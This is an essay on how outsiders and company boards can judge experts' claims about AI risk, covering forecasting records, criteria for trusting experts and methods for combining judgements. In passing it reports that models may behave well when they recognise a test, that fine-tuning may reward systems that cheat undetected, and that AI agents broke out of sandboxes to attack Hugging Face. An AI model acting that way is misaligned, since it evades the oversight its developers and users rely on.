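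Feedback is much poorer for faults that nobody finds. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, the tester sees no faults and concludes that her test was sound. Like the physician with the unwashed hands, she will only become more confident with practice. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, so this problem may be growing. Because a tester can miss faults in this way, her alarm should count for more than her reassurance. She only has to notice that a familiar pattern has broken to be alarmed, but her reassurance is worth something only if she has already met every kind of failure that matters.

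Goldfarb and colleagues, most of whom work at an evaluation company called Forum AI, tried to turn this kind of skill into written standards. They interviewed senior practitioners about particular AI answers, using methods adapted from Klein's, and other experts then applied the resulting standards to answers about the news. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the experts scored between 0.69 and 0.83 when judging the quality of sources, and 0.72 when judging political neutrality. That is respectable for qualities so hard to define, though experts can agree and still be wrong. The company also suggests that intelligence analysis may satisfy Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among the professions whose experienced members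 performed poorly.

### Predicting next year's models

Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored so far have fairly consistently been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others experts on particular threats, to predict events connected with AI, war, disease and climate. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. One was whether AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which they did that month. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

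The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Experts thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two crude rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Meehl would have expected this result, although many of the questions suited the rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

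A group with more faith in AI did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, most of them early in their careers and recruited through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half of them expected that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

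| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
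| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some of the starting values were already out of date. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent, which makes the forecast of 40 less remarkable. The errors are larger lower down the table, where the questions are about effects in the world. The respondents also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many of them had reasoned, probably correctly, that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, but they underestimated how much a model could help someone with only basic training, which is the judgement a company's biological threshold depends on.

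Progress in 2026 again outran most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own for the institute's expert panel in August 2025. He had expected AI to reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected but less than the AI Digest's respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. The score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. The panel's forecast was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of a 60 per cent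 chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. They have a commercial motive to talk progress up, but they also see models before anyone else does, and over this period their inside knowledge seems to have outweighed the motive. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and marked his own, so his ranking deserves less trust than the institute's scores. He also notes that most forecasters were right on one important question, since AI has so far had no large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

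Forecasts of AI progress a year ahead partly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Progress has some regularity, since scores on many benchmarks have followed a trend, although the trend steepened after 2024. Feedback takes months to arrive and nobody has been through many rounds of it, but it does seem to help. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had identified two mistakes, one of which was expecting progress to fall back towards its older, slower rate, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Human forecasters may not keep their advantage over machines for long. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI forecasters on general questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

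A company can allow for its experts' errors if they are consistently in the same direction. If its experts tend to overestimate how long models take to reach dangerous capabilities, and they predict that a model will reach one in two years, it would be wise to have the safeguards ready in one year.

### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

When an expert says there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a global disaster, neither condition holds. AI has never caused such a disaster, so nobody knows which cues predict one. Practice does not help either, because decisions to release or withhold a model give almost no feedback about this risk. Executives who withhold a model never learn what would have happened, and those who release one without incident learn very little. Suppose a reckless company releases ten models, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.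 The chance that none of them does is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90 per cent, and the executives will then probably conclude that their judgement is good.

A good record of forecasting next year's events gives little guidance on whose estimates of catastrophic risk to trust. Among its 2022 participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 scored questions and how likely people thought the various catastrophes were. The good short-range forecasters therefore had no distinctive view of these risks that others could adopt.

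Opinions about the far future do respond to events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The superforecasters moved towards the experts, which is reasonable after their poor record on benchmarks. Nobody will know for many years whether either group is right.

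An expert's intuition is more reliable when it comes from long practice in a field with stable regularities. In 1942, Hans Bethe instantly disbelieved that a bomb could ignite the air. He had such practice, having already worked out which nuclear reactions power the stars. Arthur Compton had no comparable practice behind his figure for the odds of catastrophe. An AI researcher's estimate of the chance of disaster is usually more like Compton's. Her arguments may still be excellent, and other people can examine them step by step, but her expertise adds little weight to a percentage she reaches by feel.

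An executive may ask the same researcher many different questions in one meeting and easily forget that the researcher's intuition may be more reliable on some than on others. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may handle accounts well but miss signs of fraud. They also think that both the professionals and the people watching them have trouble seeing where the skill ends. Engineers and weather forecasters usually decline to judge matters outside their competence, which Kahneman and Klein connect with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. AI safety doesn't have much of any of these yet.

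The two psychologists do recommend one way to use unvalidated hunches. In a premortem, which Klein devised, a team about to commit to a plan imagines that the plan has already ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and then they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and they find it easier to voice a doubt when the exercise requires one. An employee with a bad feeling about a launch would at least have to put it into words while there was still time to run another test.

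## How outsiders can tell which expert to trust

Most people with a stake in a release decision cannot examine the model themselves. A company director with a background in finance, or a senator's aide, would struggle to interpret the raw test results even if the company shared them. They have to rely on experts, and eminent experts contradict each other on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Philosophers have proposed several tests that outsiders can use to choose between experts, and some are much more useful than others for AI.

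### Believing what we cannot check

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that he can rationally believe many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If a layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for a claim, the layperson has good reasons to believe it, even without understanding the expert's reasoning. The layperson can also rely on a chain of people, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence.

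Hardwig thinks that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. One regional group spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

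Hardwig thinks a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. He is less helpful when honest experts disagree. He thinks a layperson who can't find out which of them is better should suspend belief, or admit to choosing on some non-rational basis.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful that a novice can rationally prefer one of two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of the two, their interests and biases, and their track records.

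A novice usually can't tell whether an argument's technical premises are true or how strongly they support its conclusion, but can still watch how experts debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. However, a practised debater or a well-coached witness can look well informed without being so. Many novices also see only a shortened account of the debate in the press.

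Degrees, jobs and prizes show that established experts in a field think someone has mastered its methods. That is weak evidence that the person can be trusted if the whole field has the same blind spot. Goldman notes that researchers competing for money may habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is.

An expert's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of that difference may not be due to bias, since a company might pay mainly for studies of drugs it expects to do well. A reader who knows only who paid should still give a favourable company-funded study less weight. This test fails when both experts have something to gain, or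 when everyone in the field does.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. A novice who watches an astronomer repeatedly get such predictions right can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something the novice doesn't. But novices can rarely get hold of track records. A juror, for instance, can't look up how often each expert witness has been right. And nobody yet has a track record of predicting catastrophes caused by AI.

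### When a second opinion adds nothing

Agreement from other experts seems the simplest evidence to use, since anyone can count heads. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the count can mislead. Suppose that expert *A* believes a claim *H*. The weight a novice should give to this depends on how much more likely *A* would be to believe *H* if it were true than if it were false. If expert *B* believes *H* as well, the novice multiplies by a second ratio:

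P(*A* believes *H* | *H* true) / P(*A* believes *H* | *H* false) × P(*B* believes *H* | *A* does, *H* true) / P(*B* believes *H* | *A* does, *H* false)

Suppose *A* would believe the claim 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio of these two figures is 4, so learning that *A* believes the claim takes a novice from even odds to 80 per cent confidence. If *B* is equally good, has investigated separately and also believes the claim, *B*'s ratio is 4 too. Multiplying the ratios gives 16, which raises the novice's confidence to 94 per cent. But if *B* believes whatever *A* believes, *B* would agree with *A* whether or not the claim were true. *B*'s ratio is then 1, and the novice should stay at 80 per cent, however many such followers *A* has.

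This can happen even if *B* does not always follow *A*. If *B* agrees with *A* only 40 per cent of the time, but is just as likely to agree when *A* is wrong as when *A* is right, the ratio is still 1. *B*'s agreement is evidence only if *B* had some chance of catching *A*'s mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or looking hard for flaws in *A*'s reasons. Agreement among a small group of independent experts can therefore be stronger evidence than agreement among a large group who all learned their views from the same place.

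In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. The algebra is sound if a follower is as likely to accept *A*'s view when it is false as when it is true, but real followers may not be like that. If people choose their leader because she has often been right, the size of her following is some evidence that she is right again. A novice who can't find out how people came to agree doesn't know whether the number who agree is evidence.

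### Anderson's criteria

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turned this kind of advice into a checklist for anyone with a high-school education and web access. Her first test is expertise. She ranks laypeople lowest, followed by scientists from other fields, people who regularly publish in the relevant field, and finally its leaders, whom a layperson can recognise by such things as major prizes.

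Her second test is honesty. Conflicts of interest count against a person, as do faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. The third test is whether the person answers to other experts. Someone fails it if they keep repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted and do not reply to the refutation. A layperson can often see this without understanding the science. In Anderson's example, a man says there are no fossils of transitional species, a palaeontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the man repeats his claim.

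Finally, the layperson should check surveys of experts, reviews of published research, or statements by bodies such as national academies to see whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson advises accepting a consensus even if a few scientists dissent, and suspending judgement if there isn't one. She tried this out on climate change using little more than Wikipedia. In one survey she found there, 97 per cent of actively publishing climatologists thought human activity contributed significantly to warming.

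Her ladder can miss people who know a great deal but have no credentials. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local sheep farmers knew things about how sheep and rainwater behaved there that mattered for managing the contamination, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

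Harry Collins, who had studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans used this case to separate two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it, which the farmers had. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about a field with the people who work in it, which the farmers lacked when they dealt with scientists. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) summarises their scheme by saying that a person with only interactional expertise "may understand, but cannot do". Beer-mat knowledge, as they call it, ranks below both and is like knowing how a bishop moves without being able to play chess.

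Outsiders mostly hear experts talk and rarely see them work, so they can easily mistake someone who can discuss a field for someone who can do the work. A commentator who has read every report an AI company has published may speak about evaluations more fluently than an engineer who runs them. He may also explain the experts' disagreements very well, but he has probably never had to work out why a test gave a strange result.

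### Do people apply such tests fairly?

The main objection to this is that people decide which experts to trust by what those experts conclude. Anderson herself reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When an author said that global warming was a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 per cent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same author said that the risk was low, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent.

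Anderson replies that people can apply the tests but are often not inclined to, and she blames social conditions that could change. One is news coverage that gives weak dissent equal space. In one analysis, nearly 60 per cent of articles on climate change in two leading American newspapers suggested uncertainty about whether it was happening or what caused it, compared with 9 per cent in newspapers from New Zealand and Finland. Another condition is that Americans increasingly live among people who share their politics.

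*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises the more basic objection that judging the experts instead of the issue doesn't reliably give novices a better justified opinion either. This seems right for close calls between two qualified people, and Goldman admits that a novice's position is often daunting. But the objection seems too pessimistic about easy cases, such as a petition against climate science on which most of the 31,000 signatories did not claim a degree in a relevant subject. Kahan's subjects also had very little to go on besides credentials and a conclusion. A board director with a week to spare could also look into the experts' interests and past statements, and she could guard against her own bias by deciding what would count against an expert before learning which side each one is on.

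### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. In October 2025, Hinton and Bengio, but not LeCun, signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

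Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were even further apart by the autumn of 2026. In September, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton whether the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10 per cent. He answered that 10 per cent was not unreasonable, though the chance was very hard to estimate because people have never made anything cleverer than themselves. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, a Chinese news report by 董, gives this answer in full, but its summary says Hinton puts the chance above 10 per cent, which shows how second-hand accounts can distort an expert's view. In November, CBS News reported Bengio's warning in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

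Outsiders can't choose between the three by credentials, because all of them are on the top rung of Anderson's ladder. Hinton also has a Nobel Prize and Bengio is the most cited living scientist, but neither earned that distinction by estimating the chance of a catastrophe. All three have contributory expertise in building neural networks, and they disagree in part about whether it carries over to predicting what much more capable systems will do to society.

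A two-to-one split among the three is very weak evidence, because they have known and influenced each other for decades and wrote a well-known survey of deep learning together in 2015. Counting more experts doesn't solve the problem, since their views may not be independent either. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave similar warnings at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, but a speaker at lectures named after Hinton would probably share some of his worries. LeCun claims that many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with the risks of AI, and that they have an agenda. If he is right about where their views came from, their number is weaker evidence, though their views could still be correct.

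Track records don't help much either. All three were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were not. But in 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, and radiologists still have plenty of work. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and within about a year such models were answering questions like that correctly. LeCun's underestimate is perhaps more relevant now than Hinton's overestimate, because part of LeCun's case is that current AI isn't clever enough to be dangerous, and most forecasters have also underestimated AI progress.

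Their arguments give an outsider more to evaluate. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October, called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. He also said that companies can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

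In a September blog post, Bengio had already raised a difficulty with relying on gradual progress for protection. He suspected that companies' attempts to fix bad behaviour might only be hiding it, because they end up rewarding AI systems that cheat without getting caught. If so, fine-tuning would be part of the problem, and gradual progress would give less protection than LeCun expects because people could miss the warning signs. LeCun's remarks in Seoul did not address this.

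Experts also interpret the same incident differently. LeCun says the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blames the badly designed "sandboxes" meant to contain them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, also blames weak containment for the summer's attacks. Bengio thinks recent events show that AI can plan over days or weeks. Both views could be right, since a better sandbox might have stopped the agents, but it is still worrying that they would go that far to complete a task.

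In August 2025 Hinton and LeCun came close to agreeing on a remedy. Hinton wanted AI to care about people as a mother cares about her child, and LeCun replied that he had long proposed building in guardrails such as obedience to humans and empathy. They seem to disagree less about whether a very capable AI would need such guardrails than about how hard it is to make them work. An outsider can at least ask each side for evidence on that question. LeCun has called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded" and "crazy", but that isn't evidence of how hard the guardrails are to build.

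Outsiders can distinguish the three a little by their interests. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which he founded after leaving Meta. In Seoul he said that AI which relies on what it has learned doesn't understand the real world well enough, and that robots will need a completely new kind of system. He would gain if investors agreed, and he would probably lose from strict rules on AI development. But he dismissed fears of an AI takeover years before he started the company. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit laboratory he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI, and donors who are worried about AI are more likely to support it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. According to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*, he has even said that AI may have been a mistake, which someone protecting his life's work would be unlikely to say.

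Arguments and interests both count somewhat in favour of Hinton and Bengio. They are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they don't support any particular probability, and Hinton doesn't claim much precision for his. Anderson would tell a layperson to suspend judgement because there is no consensus. A government or a company board can suspend judgement too, but it still has to allow the next model or stop it. But it may not need to decide which expert is right. Someone who thinks LeCun is nine times as likely to be right as Hinton, and takes Hinton's 10 per cent at face value, still faces a 1 per cent chance of extinction within ten years.

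### The people who know most own shares

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun don't now work at the companies that build the leading models, so they can't see some of what employees there see. Bengio said in September 2026 that scientists at these companies often notice risks months before the public gets a model, and that society has to take their views seriously. He was speaking after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

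Goldman's tests conflict here. The employees have the best access to the evidence, so they deserve the most attention, but their salaries and often their shares depend on the company doing well. The sums can be enormous. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) links to a report that Anthropic's stock-market offering took its value above $2 trillion.

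An outsider can partly correct for an expert's conflict of interest by asking which conclusion it favours. Suppose a company scientist calls a safe model safe 95 per cent of the time but, because she owns shares in the company, also calls a dangerous model safe 60 per cent of the time. If she says a model is safe, an outsider who started at even odds should be only about 61 per cent confident that it is. If she says it is dangerous, he should be about 89 per cent confident that it is, because she would say so 40 per cent of the time about a dangerous model and only 5 per cent of the time about a safe one. These figures are invented, but whenever an expert's interest favours reassurance, her alarm is stronger evidence than her reassurance.

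This works best for warnings about a particular model that the company wants to sell. General warnings about AI are harder to interpret. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among the leaders who called in September 2026 for slower development and government review. Those measures might cost their companies money, but calling for them also advertises how powerful the companies' products are, and rules written with these companies in mind could burden smaller rivals. Gomez, whose company is one of those rivals, says that the big companies should not be the only ones to shape the rules. LeCun finds the idea that such warnings are marketing absurd, and calls talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

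Many of the employees seem sincere. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared that their work could cause serious harm. LeCun sees this as paranoia. Distress is good evidence that people believe what they say, and it counts against the idea that they are exaggerating for money. It doesn't show that they are right, and colleagues who spend so much time together don't form their views independently.

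Hardwig thought that bias did less harm among experts than between experts and the public, because other experts can test a biased colleague's arguments and will detect the bias. Researchers at universities and rival companies can do some of that testing when a model is published. If it is unreleased, nearly everyone who could detect the bias works for the same company as the biased expert and may also own shares in it.

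## Combining the judgements of many experts

A board that cannot tell which expert to believe can ask several and combine their answers. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a livestock fair in Plymouth, where 787 people had guessed what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, within 1 per cent of the true weight of 1,198. But the people who judge an AI model have usually read the same test results and talked to each other, so a group of them is less useful than the same number of people judging independently.

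### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose each expert's estimate is off by a random amount whose typical size is *σ*, and nobody's error is related to anyone else's. Some experts will guess too high and others too low, so the average of *n* estimates is typically off by only *σ*/√*n*. Sixteen such experts have a quarter of the error of one. If their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the formula becomes:

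typical error of the average = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, sixteen experts reduce the error by only 27 per cent, and a million would reduce it by 29 per cent. A company therefore gains little by adding another expert who thinks like the ones it already has.

Members of a release committee may own shares in the same company, rely on the same evaluation and have learned the same methods. Averaging their judgements does not remove an error they all share. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics mostly erred in the same direction, so a larger panel of similar people would have been wrong by about as much.

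A dominant voice can create the same problem during a single meeting. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich repeatedly estimated facts such as Swiss crime figures. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their groups became no more accurate. In a company, the first person to speak may also set the others' pay, which gives them another reason to agree.

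### The insurance audit

Daniel Kahneman returned to the failings of expert judgement in *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. Bias is the average error, so a group of judges can have a lot of one and little of the other. The two add up in a simple way:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

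Researchers measured noise, the variation between people's judgements of the same case, at an insurance company. Underwriters, who set premiums, separately priced the same realistic cases. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. The company's executives expected a typical difference of about 10 per cent, but the median was 55 per cent, roughly the gap between a premium of $10,000 and one of $17,600. Among the staff who estimated the cost of claims, the median was 43 per cent. The company lost customers when it charged too much and lost money when it charged too little, and one senior executive put the annual cost of the underwriters' noise in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

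Nobody had noticed the scatter in the underwriters' premiums, since normally only one underwriter sees each case. The researchers found it without needing to know the correct premium, so an AI company could run the same audit without knowing whether its model is safe. It could give several reviewers the same file of test results and ask each, without conferring, whether the safeguards are good enough. An even split would mean that the verdict depends heavily on who reviews the file, though unanimous agreement wouldn't show that the verdict is right, since all the reviewers could be wrong.

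### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to draw on a group's judgement without letting one member dominate. In an early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds of questionnaires, the highest answer was about twice the lowest, though the estimates were never tested.

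A Delphi study usually goes like this:

1. An organiser recruits the experts and writes the questions.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts answer again, and may change their minds or stay put.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers settle, the organiser reports the middle answer and the remaining spread.

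Members of a Delphi group answer anonymously, so they can't defer to the chief executive's answer. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experimental evidence in 1999. Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured ways of running a group.

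From the second round on, though, the experts' answers are no longer independent. Some experts change their answers because they have read a good argument, and others because they feel exposed when their answers are far from the rest of the group. An organiser who sees only the final numbers can't tell which reason led to a change, so agreement in round three is weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been in round one.

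### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives every expert an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke thought experts' influence should depend on how well they do when tested. In 1988 he and his colleagues began publishing his alternative, which he called the classical model. It combines the experts' answers by a formula and doesn't require them to agree. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

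The organiser writes two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the decision-maker needs answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the organiser knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. An unpublished report is a good source of calibration questions. General-knowledge questions are a poor choice, because experts do no better on them than anyone else, and their scores don't predict how they will do in their own field.

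For every question, each expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below the first, a 50 per cent chance that it is below the second, and a 95 per cent chance that it is below the third. Her three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If she describes her uncertainty well, the four intervals should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values over many questions.

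Take two experts who each answer ten calibration questions:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her lowest number | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between her lowest and middle numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Between her middle and highest numbers | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above her highest number | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out the scoring. Write *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> for the expected shares and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>4</sub> for an expert's actual shares. The distance between them is:

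*D* = *s*<sub>1</sub> ln(*s*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>2</sub> ln(*s*<sub>2</sub>/*p*<sub>2</sub>) + *s*<sub>3</sub> ln(*s*<sub>3</sub>/*p*<sub>3</sub>) + *s*<sub>4</sub> ln(*s*<sub>4</sub>/*p*<sub>4</sub>)

The organiser multiplies *D* by twice the number of questions and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how far such counts stray by luck:

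calibration score = P(*χ*²<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2*MD*), where *M* is the number of questions

The score is therefore roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. For the first expert, *D* is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and her calibration score is 0.83. That is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would need 0.5 or 4.5 true values in each interval, and the counts must be whole numbers. For the second expert, whose 90 per cent ranges missed the true value eight times out of ten, *D* is 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.45), or about 1.36. Multiplying by 20 gives 27.25, and her score is about 0.000005.

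An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method also gives each expert an information score, which is higher when her probability is packed into a small part of the possible range. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and someone who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The weight of expert *i* depends on both scores, *C* for calibration and *I* for information:

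*w<sub>i</sub>* = *C<sub>i</sub>I<sub>i</sub>* / (*C*<sub>1</sub>*I*<sub>1</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>*I*<sub>2</sub> + … + *C<sub>N</sub>I<sub>N</sub>*)

Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. The organiser usually chooses the cut-off that makes the combined answer score best. The organiser then multiplies each expert's probabilities on the target questions by that expert's weight and adds the results across experts.

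Information scores within one panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands or millions. Even if the second expert were three times as informative as the first, she would get about 0.002 per cent of the weight. Information scores matter more when both experts are reasonably well calibrated. In a fictional teaching example from TU Delft, where Cooke's group developed its software, one expert has a calibration score of 0.61 and another has 0.33. The second still gets more weight, 57 per cent against 43, because his ranges are much narrower.

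Small differences in calibration scores mean little. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert identical to the first one above, except that on four questions her middle number is exactly right. Her score is 0.39 instead of 0.83, because those four true values now count in the interval below her middle number. They advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and asking at least 15 calibration questions, rather than the once customary eight to ten.

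### Do the weights help?

Colson and Cooke describe how nine experts on the North American Great Lakes estimated the damage done by invasive species that had arrived by ship. All nine had strong credentials, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to less than two billionths. Only two received any weight in the weighted combination, which scored 0.93 on the calibration questions, compared with 0.04 for a combination that weighted all nine equally. The two combinations gave similar middle estimates of damage, but the equal-weight ranges were a third wider on average.

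Such poor scores are common. Of 320 experts in 33 studies, only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. These were established specialists answering questions about their own fields, and although they may have known a great deal, most could not say accurately how much they knew.

Performance weights can be expected to do well on the questions used to calculate them, so in 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested them on other questions. He removed one calibration question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it, which biases the test against his method. Cooke and Colson later held back about a fifth of the questions at a time, in every possible combination, and found that performance weights beat equal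 weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither method were better, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about once in a thousand times.

Cooke invented the method he was testing, and the comparison still used calibration questions, because the true answers to the target questions rarely become known. Hanea and Nane, who favour the method, accept that equal weights often do just as well when a decision-maker only wants a best guess, and that nobody has been able to show that better scores lead to better decisions. In 13 of the 33 studies a single expert got all the weight, so critics can fairly ask whether the result counts as a group judgement. Even so, the method did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which is respectable evidence that testing experts gives a more accurate picture of how uncertain everyone should be.

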